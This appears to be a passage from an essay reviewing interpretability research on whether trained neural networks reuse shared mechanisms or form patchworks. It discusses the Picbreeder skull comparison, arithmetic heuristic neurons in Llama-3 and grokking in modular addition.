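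In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) proposed choosing sparse autoencoders by description length. They tested this on images of handwritten digits. A dictionary of whole memorised digits would need very many entries, while one made of tiny fragments would need many of them to describe each image. The shortest descriptions used line segments, which recur in different digits.

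According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, changing the measure avoids unwanted splitting of features into ever narrower ones, gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and makes the resulting explanation unique. They also acknowledge that a dictionary entry can help to reconstruct an activation yet have little effect on what the network does next, so a short description of the activations may not describe the mechanism.

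Parameter decomposition addresses this problem by dividing up the network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a version of it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their method looks for components that

- add up to the network's original weights;
- are few in number for any one input;
- are each as simple as possible.

If the same component is active on people's names, place names and product codes, it is a candidate for a shared mechanism. Braun and colleagues searched for short descriptions of small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and recovered those mechanisms. Such a test can provide evidence that short descriptions tend to be true, because the results can be checked against the known mechanisms. But researchers chose these networks for their clear structure, and the paper leaves open how to apply the method to large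 models. The search could also give a misleading answer for a network that has no short description.

### Why networks that generalise should have structure

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a companion to their paper on virtues, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that trained networks contain compact structure to find. They start from generalisation, the ability to handle cases outside the training data. The world contains regularities, and data sampled from the world inherit them. For example, an equation and a starting position can reproduce a long list of measurements of an ideal pendulum. A network can predict new cases only by learning such regularities, or approximations to them, and its internal structure comes to reflect them. If the training data are random, the network can memorise them but has nothing to generalise from.

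Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with a version of the no-miracles argument. Hilary Putnam argued that it would be a miracle for science to predict so well if its theories were not at least approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it would likewise be a miracle for networks to predict so well if their internal representations did not correspond to anything in the world.

They then apply the same reasoning to researchers' explanations. If an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, and the activations play the roles it assigns them under intervention, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. They hold that a network's behaviour has one ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure, and that a successful explanation probably approximates it.

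The argument from generalisation gives some reason to expect structure in a network, but less reason to expect shared structure. For example, a network with one mechanism for people's names and another for place names can copy new names of both kinds, and each mechanism would reflect a real regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that networks may memorise some answers and rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb for others.

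Two different algorithms passed every intervention test on the tiny "exclusive or" network, which is a problem for the argument about researchers' explanations. A defender of the argument could reply that accidentally predicting the activations at every layer of a large model, over thousands of inputs, would be much harder.

Even if a network has structure, people may not be able to understand that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that they can the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The principle covers intelligent systems within some level of explanatory complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They present the principle as a conjecture and offer no argument for it, but they think mechanistic interpretability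 cannot succeed unless at least the weak form is true.

If a field depends on a conjecture, that is a reason to investigate it but not evidence that it is true. The conjecture is also different from a preference for unity, because people might easily understand each part of a patchwork of mechanisms, while a single mechanism that served hundreds of tasks could involve a concept that no human has.

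### Many tasks and limited room

Another argument for shared mechanisms is that a model has a fixed number of weights and many things to learn. If one part can serve three tasks, the model has more weights left for everything else. Weight decay also favors sharing, since three equally strong copies of a part incur three times the penalty of one.

This argument is persuasive only if capacity is scarce. The small transformer that Singh and colleagues trained had several induction heads doing the same job, so training tolerates some redundancy. Larger models have more capacity, but there are always rarer facts and patterns in the training text left to learn. Larger language models generally predict text better than smaller ones trained on the same data, which suggests that the smaller ones run short of capacity.

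Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, a philosopher and a neuroscientist, gave another reason in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience, Part 2* (2024). Their contravariance principle holds that the harder a task is, the less its possible solutions differ. Many different systems can distinguish a black square from a white one, but far fewer can recognise a dog from any angle in any light. Cao and Yamins were explaining why a network trained on a hard visual task might come to resemble the brain, which faces similar tasks, so their principle concerns resemblance between systems. It supports a shared mechanism within one network only if we also assume that the few remaining solutions are mostly ones that reuse their parts.

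A calculation shows how much this addition matters. Suppose half of the networks that can do three tasks use a shared mechanism and half are patchworks. If half of the sharing networks can also do a fourth task but only a tenth of the patchworks can, the odds of a shared mechanism rise from 1:1 to 5:1 among networks that can do all four. If the same proportion of each kind can do the fourth task, the odds don't change, however hard the task is. A shared mechanism could well have an advantage on a fourth task that resembles the first three, such as copying the names of films, but it is much less clear why it would have an advantage on arithmetic.

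Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) extended this reasoning to general-purpose models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, so models should converge as they are trained on more tasks. They also expected convergence because larger models are better able to find the best representation and because deep networks favour simple solutions. The preference for simple solutions comes closest to supplying what the contravariance principle lacks, because reusing a part is often simpler than learning a new one.

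Huh and colleagues tested for convergence by checking whether two models represented the same items in a set as most alike. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more. Better language models also resembled vision models more when the language models processed captions and the vision models processed the matching pictures. But this similarity reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers said they did not know whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

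Later work has weakened this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when their representations don't really match. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the models' representations still partly matched in which items were close neighbours.

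In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared language and vision models on far more items than the roughly one thousand in the original comparison, and agreement fell substantially. The remaining agreement reflected broad categories rather than fine detail. Similarly, two people may both place a photograph of a terrier near other dogs in a small album, but choose different nearest matches from a million photographs. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models did not continue the trend towards closer agreement with vision models.

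Even strong convergence would be only indirect evidence about mechanisms, because two networks could represent dogs, cats and cars in the same arrangement and still process them with different parts. A division of labour, like the one between token heads and concept heads, may also recur from model to model.

### Whether Kitcher's account allows networks to be explained

All these arguments assume that networks can be explained. Philosophers have disputed this, partly because a calculation with billions of weights seems too complicated to count as an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, replied that complexity does not make a phenomenon less explainable. They applied four established accounts of explanation to networks, including Hempel's account and two that explain events by their causes or mechanisms. On Hempel's account, for example, a deduction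 of the output can still explain it even if the deduction has a billion steps. A person may be unable to follow it, but Erasmus and colleagues distinguished explaining something from making the explanation easier to understand, which they called interpretation.

Their four accounts did not include unification. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, argued that this omission matters because it may be impossible to give a unifying explanation of a very complex network. If explaining means accounting for a lot with a little, an account that grows too complicated may stop being an explanation.

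In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) accepted that they should have discussed unification, but maintained their conclusion. They argued that networks are explainable in a way that should satisfy unificationists, and that interpretation methods can help theories of machine learning achieve unification.

Kitcher's own criteria give Erasmus and Brunet more support than one might expect. Consider the following argument pattern.

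1. The network has weights W and calculates its output from them by rule R.
2. The input is x.
3. So the output is the result of applying R to W and x.

W and R stay fixed and only the input x can change, which makes the pattern stringent. This single pattern yields every output the network can produce. The billions of numbers in W do not count against it, any more than a long list of stored name pairs would. By his criteria, a record of the network's calculations belongs to a highly unified set of derivations, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the same kind of record as an example of an explanation that fails to unify.

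Prasetya's objection is stronger on accounts that count unexplained facts, such as Friedman's and Schurz and Lambert's, because each weight in W is another fact to accept without explanation unless a theory of training can derive it from something more basic.

The pattern is also weaker than it first appears, because it yields the output for each prompt separately. To derive the general statement that the network copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, someone would have to work through every possible prompt. The induction pattern helps to derive such statements, which are the kind of conclusion an interpretability researcher wants. A unificationist who accepts the induction pattern's premises about heads E and H therefore has a reason to add it to the explanatory store, even though the weights already determine every output.

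## The case that trained networks are patchworks

Limited capacity favors reusing parts during training, but a network can produce the right outputs without reusing them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The left and right sides of the skull nearly mirror each other, so one mechanism could draw both. The network that people bred on a website seems to use one mechanism for both sides, but the one that learned the picture through ordinary training does not.

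Kumar and colleagues use four terms for the difference.

- A *fractured* representation splits one concept into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts.
- An *entangled* representation lets things that should be independent affect one another.
- A *unified* representation has a single mechanism for all cases of a concept.
- A *factored* representation keeps independent things separate.

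The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained in the usual way, towards one fixed objective, tend to be both fractured and entangled. A network that counted bricks with one mechanism and apples with another would be fractured. It would also be entangled if the kind of object changed the total. Fracture alone makes the shared-structure assumption fail.

### Two networks that draw one skull

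Each network in the comparison draws a single image. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs that pixel's colour. The finished image therefore records everything the network does. Each internal neuron also has an activation at every pixel, so researchers can display its whole behaviour as a picture.

The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website that showed people 15 images at a time, each generated by a different small network. Users picked their favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated and combined the networks behind them to make the next 15. The algorithm also added neurons and connections. It had no target image, and users could follow whatever they found interesting.

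Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in a standard layered form that does the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and used gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to train it to draw the skull. The loss measured only errors in the colours of the 65,536 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the trained network's skull looked identical to the original.

In pictures of the evolved network's neurons, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Many of the trained network's neurons instead show irregular, fine-grained patterns that look little like a skull, and symmetry appears only in the output, after 12 layers.

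The researchers also varied one weight at a time to see how the image changed. In the evolved network, one weight opens the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull and almost always breaks its symmetry. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side.

The disorder also appeared in networks made only of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it doesn't depend on the unusual mix of neuron types that the evolved networks use. Kumar and colleagues then used a standard statistical method to check whether the trained network was more orderly in combinations of neurons than in single ones, and found only slightly more order. They also varied weights in random combinations, a test that doesn't depend on which combinations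 of neurons one looks at, and the contrast between the evolved and trained networks remained.

If one mechanism drew both sides of the trained network's skull, changing that mechanism should change both sides alike. The broken symmetry is therefore good evidence against a shared mechanism, but weaker evidence for a tidy patchwork, in which one could alter the left side without changing the right.

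The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained network. Picbreeder's users chose among mutated networks, so they favoured networks in which small weight changes produce recognisable new images. Varying one weight at a time tests almost the same property, which the other network's training never rewarded.

The task also removes most of the reasons to expect shared mechanisms. The network is trained on every pixel and never has to handle a new case, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument from generalisation doesn't apply. It learns only one image, so no other tasks compete for capacity. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy domain and that training on a great many skulls might produce a unified network. They also don't attribute the result entirely to gradient descent, because in an earlier experiment the same kind of evolution produced larger, more bloated networks when it had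 to match a fixed target image.

### Changing the wiring, the search and the loss

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can find more orderly networks if something else pushes it towards them. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept an evolved network's sparse wiring but trained the remaining weights from random values. The result was partly organised, with many symmetric neurons. They also repeatedly removed neurons from ordinary trained networks when those neurons nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric neuron pictures.

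Do and colleagues scored each network by changing its weights one at a time and asking an AI model whether the image still showed the same object. Networks that other methods had cut to the same size scored zero. For each image, scores peaked at a particular number of layers. The score is only indirect evidence of shared mechanisms, because a skull can still be recognisable after a weight change makes it lopsided.

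The search method also matters. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with an AI model that can interpret images. This search evolved a network that draws a skull, and varying its weights changed the image fairly smoothly, which did not happen with the trained network. Even so, no weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent but changed the loss. They added a second network to compress the activations of the first, and penalised the first when its activations were hard to compress. Networks trained this way to draw the butterfly had more symmetric neurons. The method worked better from some random starts than others, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body a little less accurately. The trade-off shows that matching the image and having a regular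 internal structure are separate goals.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a practical advantage of shared mechanisms. (Both are also co-authors of the skull study and the work on compression.) Their simplest case is the V-shaped function |x|. They built a network by hand that computes

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and then passes the sum through a shared weight. Changing that weight changes the slope of both arms of the V. They compared this network with trained networks that produced the same V.

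They then retrained each network on positive inputs only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it back to 1, and repeated this cycle 20 times. They measured forgetting on negative inputs. When the slope changed in small enough steps, the hand-built network stayed much closer to the original V than the trained ones did. The hand-built network had no advantage when the new target was a sawtooth, which does not share the V's symmetry. Evolved image networks also forgot less than trained ones, provided the new images suited their structure.

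The results suggest that a researcher could test for shared mechanisms without a picture of every neuron, by retraining a network on one kind of case and checking whether its behaviour on another kind changes to match. Lehman and Stanley also note that the same data can have more than one unified representation. For example, |x| between −1 and 1 is part of a repeating triangular wave. A preference for unity would not determine which of the two a network had learned.

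### Inconsistent answers from language models

Kumar and colleagues think large models may have the same defects. When they asked GPT-3 for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials, but it answered 10 in all three when the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed when the list contained words. Its image generator could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

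They infer that the models use different mechanisms for different objects. But a model with one mechanism for addition could still give a wrong total if that mechanism received the wrong numbers from the sentence about chickens. The error shows that some part of the processing differs, but not which part. Correct answers are equally inconclusive. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake about animals, but the trained skull network also produced a perfect output.

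Evidence from inside a model is more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network keeps track of the board partly through narrow rules, such as one that applies only if the last move was at A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A person would learn one rule for capturing pieces anywhere on the board.

Sheppard and colleagues consider the evidence on current language models mixed. They cite an 18.3% drop in how well GPT-5 followed instructions after researchers reworded prompts without changing their meaning. They also cite studies that found orderly arrangements of activations for colours, days of the week and counting. They suggest that models may have more unified representations of topics that appear often in their training data. If so, even an accurate unified account of how a model does a common task would be weak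 evidence about how it does a rare one.

### Why training might stop at a patchwork

*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a philosophical account, based on three claims, of why patchworks might be the default.

1. Availability: a network with enough capacity can fit its training data in many ways, including with separate resources for different cases.
2. Discoverability: small weight changes tend to reach solutions that work locally before they reach one that works everywhere.
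3. Stability: once a patchwork fits the training data, the loss gives little or no reason to change it.

Freeborn's conditionality thesis is that unity generally requires conditions that counteract these tendencies. Two such conditions are a sustained pressure towards simplicity, such as weight decay, and a simple regularity that the network can represent. Freeborn offers the thesis as a framework for Prasetya's dispute with Erasmus and Brunet, since some networks would have unified mechanisms and others would not. He also calls patchworks "monstrous", a term from Votsis, because how a patchwork handles one case gives no evidence about how it handles another.

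As evidence of availability, Freeborn cites a 2017 experiment in which networks learned completely random labels without error. This proves that networks can memorise, but memorising was the only way to fit those labels because they contained no regularity. The same kind of network generalises well on structured data, and the experiment doesn't show how often the network uses a patchwork to do so.

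Freeborn also illustrates availability with the spline theory of neural networks. A network of ReLU neurons divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. In his example, a small network learned to approximate the smooth surface of a doughnut, including its hole, with flat facets, without representing the surface as smooth.

But flat pieces do not have to come from separate mechanisms. Lehman and Stanley's hand-built V has two straight pieces, and one weight sets the slope of both. Subtracting 1/2 from |x| and taking the absolute value again folds the graph into four pieces between −1 and 1. Each further fold can double the number, so ten folds can produce 1,024 pieces that all share the same 20 ReLU neurons. Conversely, a network of smooth neurons has no flat pieces but could still use different neurons for different cases.

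The spline picture therefore describes the shape of a network's function but does not show whether the network reuses its parts. Freeborn accepts that local pieces can capture real structure if they are coherently organised. His thesis does not depend on flat pieces, since he extends it to transformers, arguing that they too can fit data in many ways.

The evidence for discoverability is that networks often learn shortcuts. For example, a network may recognise animals by the texture of their fur instead of their shape. Such a shortcut is fragile, but it isn't necessarily a patchwork. If the network uses texture for every animal, its rule may be as unified as the correct one.

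The skull experiment supports discoverability better. Picbreeder's lineage became symmetric long before it looked like a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry. The trained network moved directly towards the target and did not organise its layers around the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when a language model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus needs some arithmetic before the model has a good general method, so the model might develop separate arithmetic for calculus. This is plausible, but they did not test it in a language model.

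Stability is the most important of the three claims, because patchworks that form early would matter much less if training later replaced them. Freeborn writes that a network will keep its patchwork indefinitely without added pressure, but Sheppard and colleagues' results suggest that this is too strong. They trained small transformers on half of the problems in division modulo 97, where the answer is always a whole number from 0 to 96. With weight decay, the networks took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems. Without it, all eight networks still reached that accuracy, after a median of 1.255 million steps.

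Weight decay made the change about 13 times faster but was not necessary for it. A network can keep changing partly because its loss never reaches exactly zero. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.99 to 0.999 still lowers the loss from about 0.010 to 0.001. The remaining loss doesn't by itself favour a unified mechanism, so we need a further explanation of why these networks eventually generalised.

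Freeborn's argument is still a good reason not to infer a shared mechanism from low loss alone. It gives weaker support to the claim that most networks are patchworks, because that depends on how often capacity limits, weight decay or the variety of tasks push networks toward shared mechanisms.

### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

Arithmetic in language models is Freeborn's main example of a patchwork that persists. Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. They found neurons that affect arithmetic answers and sorted them by the numbers they respond to or promote. Some respond to numbers in a certain range, and others promote answers with a certain remainder or pattern of digits.

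Several rough rules can combine into an exact answer. Suppose for 36 + 59 one neuron promotes every answer from 90 to 99 and another promotes every answer that ends in 5. Only 95 gets both boosts. Ten neurons for ranges and ten for last digits could pick out any answer from 0 to 99. A list of memorised sums would need 5,050 entries to cover the same answers. A bag of heuristics like this has no single part that adds every pair of numbers, but it reuses its parts far more than a list does.

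*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) describes other accounts of the arithmetic, including symbolic pattern matching, separate routes for approximate size and exact digits, and geometric representations of numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes a geometric account. In such accounts, a number corresponds to a position on one or more circles, and adding numbers means adding angles.

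On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 59 is at nine tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5, the last digit of the sum, 95. The same operation works for any pair of numbers. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 might respond to that position on the circle. The two accounts could then both be right, with one shared operation supplying information to many specialised neurons.

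Naganna and colleagues' own data are consistent with this possibility. They labeled the neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for addition across several problem formats. For problems written in symbols, about 79% of the labels described the answer rather than the numbers to add. They assigned these answer labels by looking at which answers each neuron promotes, so the labels describe the neuron's effect on the output but not how the model worked out which answers to promote.

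Their data also cast doubt on Freeborn's suggestion that language models learn arithmetic piecemeal partly because they break numbers into fragments. The Llama-3 models in this study represent every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token, and they still have these specialised neurons.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues asked whether three Llama-3 models use the same neurons for a calculation whether it is written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. They used a fast approximation to find neurons that might matter for each format, then patched the best candidates one at a time to measure their effects more exactly. They compared the top-ranked neurons in the later half of Llama-3-8B, where the answer becomes readable from the activations. The overlap between formats was greatest when they kept about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell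 as they added lower-ranked ones.

The shared neurons were important in all three formats. When Naganna and colleagues ablated all the other neurons in the later layers, the correct answer to addition and subtraction problems kept nearly all of its usual strength, as long as roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer remained. Removing only the shared neurons quickly weakened the correct answer, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

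They also took problems that Llama-3-8B solved as code or in words but got wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. The results for division were more variable. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost no errors.

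The researchers conclude that such failures come mostly from different activations in a shared circuit, rather than from separate circuits. Kumar and colleagues overlooked this possibility when they drew their inference from GPT-3's mistakes, although nobody has shown that it explains the case of the chickens. The intervention does not show what caused the errors, because the copied activations come from a run in which the model had already found the answer, and they may just carry that answer into the failed run. The fault could lie in an earlier, format-specific mechanism that finds the numbers in the text.

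There is some reason to suspect such a mechanism. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work that found a small set of attention connections sufficient to transmit the numbers in a direct calculation, but not in word problems or code. Their own interventions left the attention heads and the earlier layers intact, so the results do not show that the whole route from question to answer is shared.

The neurons' roles also vary between formats. On average, only 30.6% belonged to exactly the same families of heuristics in all three, though for addition the figure was 53.9%. Most of the rest had partly overlapping labels, and the overlap was well above chance.

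The arithmetic neurons can therefore each handle only part of a task and still be shared across formats. If a neuron promotes answers from 90 to 99 in code, it probably does something similar in a word problem. But finding that neuron gives little reason to expect another that promotes answers ending in 5. A unifying explanation that groups "36 + 59" with the same sum in Python is well supported for the later layers, but one that attributes all addition to a single algorithm needs separate evidence.

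### Neurons with one main job

Two results from autumn 2026 suggest that networks are less entangled than many researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. His estimate treats positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron could have a different job for each sign. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

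These findings count against one part of Kumar and colleagues' position, the suggestion that neurons with several unrelated functions are probably a consequence of fractured, entangled circuitry. If such neurons are uncommon, they are weak evidence that large models have this problem. The connections between neurons could still be entangled, so that a change meant for one behaviour also alters another.

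The findings are weak evidence for or against fracture, because knowing that each neuron has one job is not enough to know how many neurons have the same job. A network that stored a thousand pairs of names in a thousand separate neurons would be extremely fractured, even though each neuron would have only one job.

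## When training produces one shared mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect training to produce compact structure in networks that generalise, while Freeborn argues that it produces a unified mechanism only under special conditions. The best-studied test case is modular addition, where small networks often memorise answers first and learn a general method much later.

Addition modulo 113 gives the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of these pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation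 "grokking".

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by adding angles, as in the geometric account of language models' arithmetic. Let P be the modulus, k a whole number, and w = 2πk/P. The calculation has three steps.

1. The network converts a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. Its attention heads and MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
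   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, it computes
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
   and adds the result to the logit of c, which is the score an answer has before the network turns scores into probabilities.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then a whole number of turns. With a single k and a modulus of 113, the best wrong answer would still score 0.998, so the network adds the results for five values of k.

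A modulus of 5 shows why this helps. For 3 + 4, the right answer is 2.

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The interventions fit this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Most of the MLP's neurons each respond to a single frequency, but every frequency contributes to the answer for every pair. The network therefore uses one mechanism for all pairs, although other networks may add by a different algorithm.

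Nanda and colleagues also measured how much the network relied on these frequencies during training. It only memorised answers until about pass 1,400. The rotation mechanism then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only when the memorised answers faded. So for thousands of passes, the network contained a largely complete shared mechanism that nobody could have detected from its accuracy.

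### Why a general mechanism can displace memorised answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason for the change. A network that answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by increasing its logits. But larger logits normally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Weight decay tends to strengthen the more efficient circuit and weaken the other.

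A memorising circuit has to store something for each new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the data grow, while a circuit that actually adds doesn't have to change. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Suppose the general circuit uses 100 units of squared weight whatever the amount of data, and memorising needs 0.05 units per example. The critical size is then 2,000 examples. Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one, since otherwise generalisation would not be delayed.

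Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on addition modulo 113.

- Memorising should become less efficient with more data, and generalising should not. They trained networks on random labels to isolate memorisation, and on large datasets to isolate the general circuit. Both results matched the prediction, with a lot of variation between runs.
- A network that has learned to add should lose the ability if it continues training on too few examples. This happened, with a sharp drop from high accuracy on unseen pairs to almost zero. The researchers call it ungrokking.
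- The size at which ungrokking occurs should not depend on the strength of weight decay. The accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- Near the critical size, some networks might end up with a mixture of both circuits and mediocre accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did.

The theory did not strictly imply the fourth result, ungrokking, but the result is impressive evidence for it because nobody would have expected ungrokking without the theory. Ungrokking also complicates Freeborn's claim about stability. The network went back to memorising even though it already had a shared mechanism that answered every remaining training example correctly. If a patchwork can persist because it fits the training data, one might expect that shared mechanism to persist for the same reason.

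Induction heads may behave similarly. Varma and colleagues cite work in which memorised answers replaced in-context learning from induction heads later in training, but only without weight decay. They suspect that circuit efficiency explains this as well.

However, their theory covers competition between a general circuit and a memorised list, not between a shared mechanism and a patchwork. A network might have one adding mechanism for even values of a and another for odd values. It would need roughly twice the squared weight of a single mechanism, but this amount would not grow with more data. More examples can therefore make a memorised list uncompetitive without eliminating a patchwork of a few general rules. Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on there being no circuits intermediate between the general circuit and the memorised list, and they expect realistic tasks to involve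 many circuits of widely varying efficiency.

### Whether grokking needs weight decay

Many accounts of grokking treat weight decay as essential, and the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not generalise without it or another form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that others had seen grokking without weight decay, and called this the biggest limitation of their explanation. Sheppard and colleagues' division networks are a recent example of grokking without weight decay.

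Part of the apparent need for weight decay comes from rounding errors. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, noticed that after memorising the data, a network keeps lowering its loss by scaling up all its logits, which doesn't change its answers. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's logit exceeds the others by about 16.6, the wrong answers' contribution is lost to rounding when it is added to 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the learning signal for the right answer disappears. Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns logits into probabilities with one that avoids this problem. Their networks then learned arithmetic modulo 113 without regularisation, even though the weight norm rose substantially.

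Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, kept the usual function but corrected how computers calculate it. They trained networks without weight decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard calculation, accuracy on unseen pairs reached 61%, then collapsed to 23% when the rounding error set in. With the corrected calculation, it kept rising to 85%. The correction also raised the accuracy of networks trained with weight decay on addition modulo 31, from 94% to 100%.

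Theory also gives reasons to expect grokking without weight decay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) attributes the delay to a network that starts out "lazy", fitting the data almost like a linear model with fixed features, and learns new features only later. In that account, weight decay is neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) agrees for classification, but holds that grokking requires weight decay on tasks with numerical targets. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, whose main example was fitting a polynomial.

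Too much weight decay can be worse than none. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a model simple enough to solve with equations. Each example has one weak feature that always reveals the right label and many noise features that match the labels only by chance. The model quickly fits the training labels with the noise and learns the real feature slowly, so generalisation can come late even without weight decay. If the real feature has strength ε and the weight decay is λ, the model's final reliance on that feature is

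1 − λ/(εq), or zero if this is negative,

where q is the share of the labels' variation that the noise features cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1. For ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.0001 reduces the final reliance from 1 to 0.9, and a weight decay of 0.001 reduces it to zero. The penalty then prevents the model from learning the only feature that generalises.

Real networks show a similar range of outcomes. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs of addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and strengths of weight decay. Some networks only memorised, others grokked, others fitted the training data and then lost that fit, and the rest never fitted it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold for the rotation structure to form in its two-layer networks. Weight decay often helps, and may be indispensable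 in some setups, but its use alone is weak evidence that a network learned a general mechanism. The delay itself is not important here either. When Prieto and colleagues encoded the numbers more compactly, which made memorising harder, their networks generalised from the start.

### One algorithm in 154 neurons or 254

Two networks can learn the same algorithm but spread it very differently across their neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Under standard training, the rotation algorithm effectively used about 154 of them. When the researchers rescaled the learning signals to be the same size for every neuron, it used about 254. Accuracy on unseen pairs was slightly lower, at 97.6% rather than 99.8%.

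Weight decay in its simplest form does not determine how many neurons a network uses. Suppose we replace a ReLU neuron with n copies whose incoming and outgoing weights are all smaller by a factor of √n. Each copy contributes 1/n of the original output and 1/n of the original penalty, so neither total changes. Redundant copies that work together on the same cases can therefore add nothing to the penalty, whereas separate mechanisms for different cases must each be strong enough to work alone.

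The spread-out networks were more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons, but the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that addition had left almost unused. A claim that a network uses a shared mechanism should therefore specify the operation and the cases it covers, which are separate from the number of neurons involved.

### Two adders for the same operation

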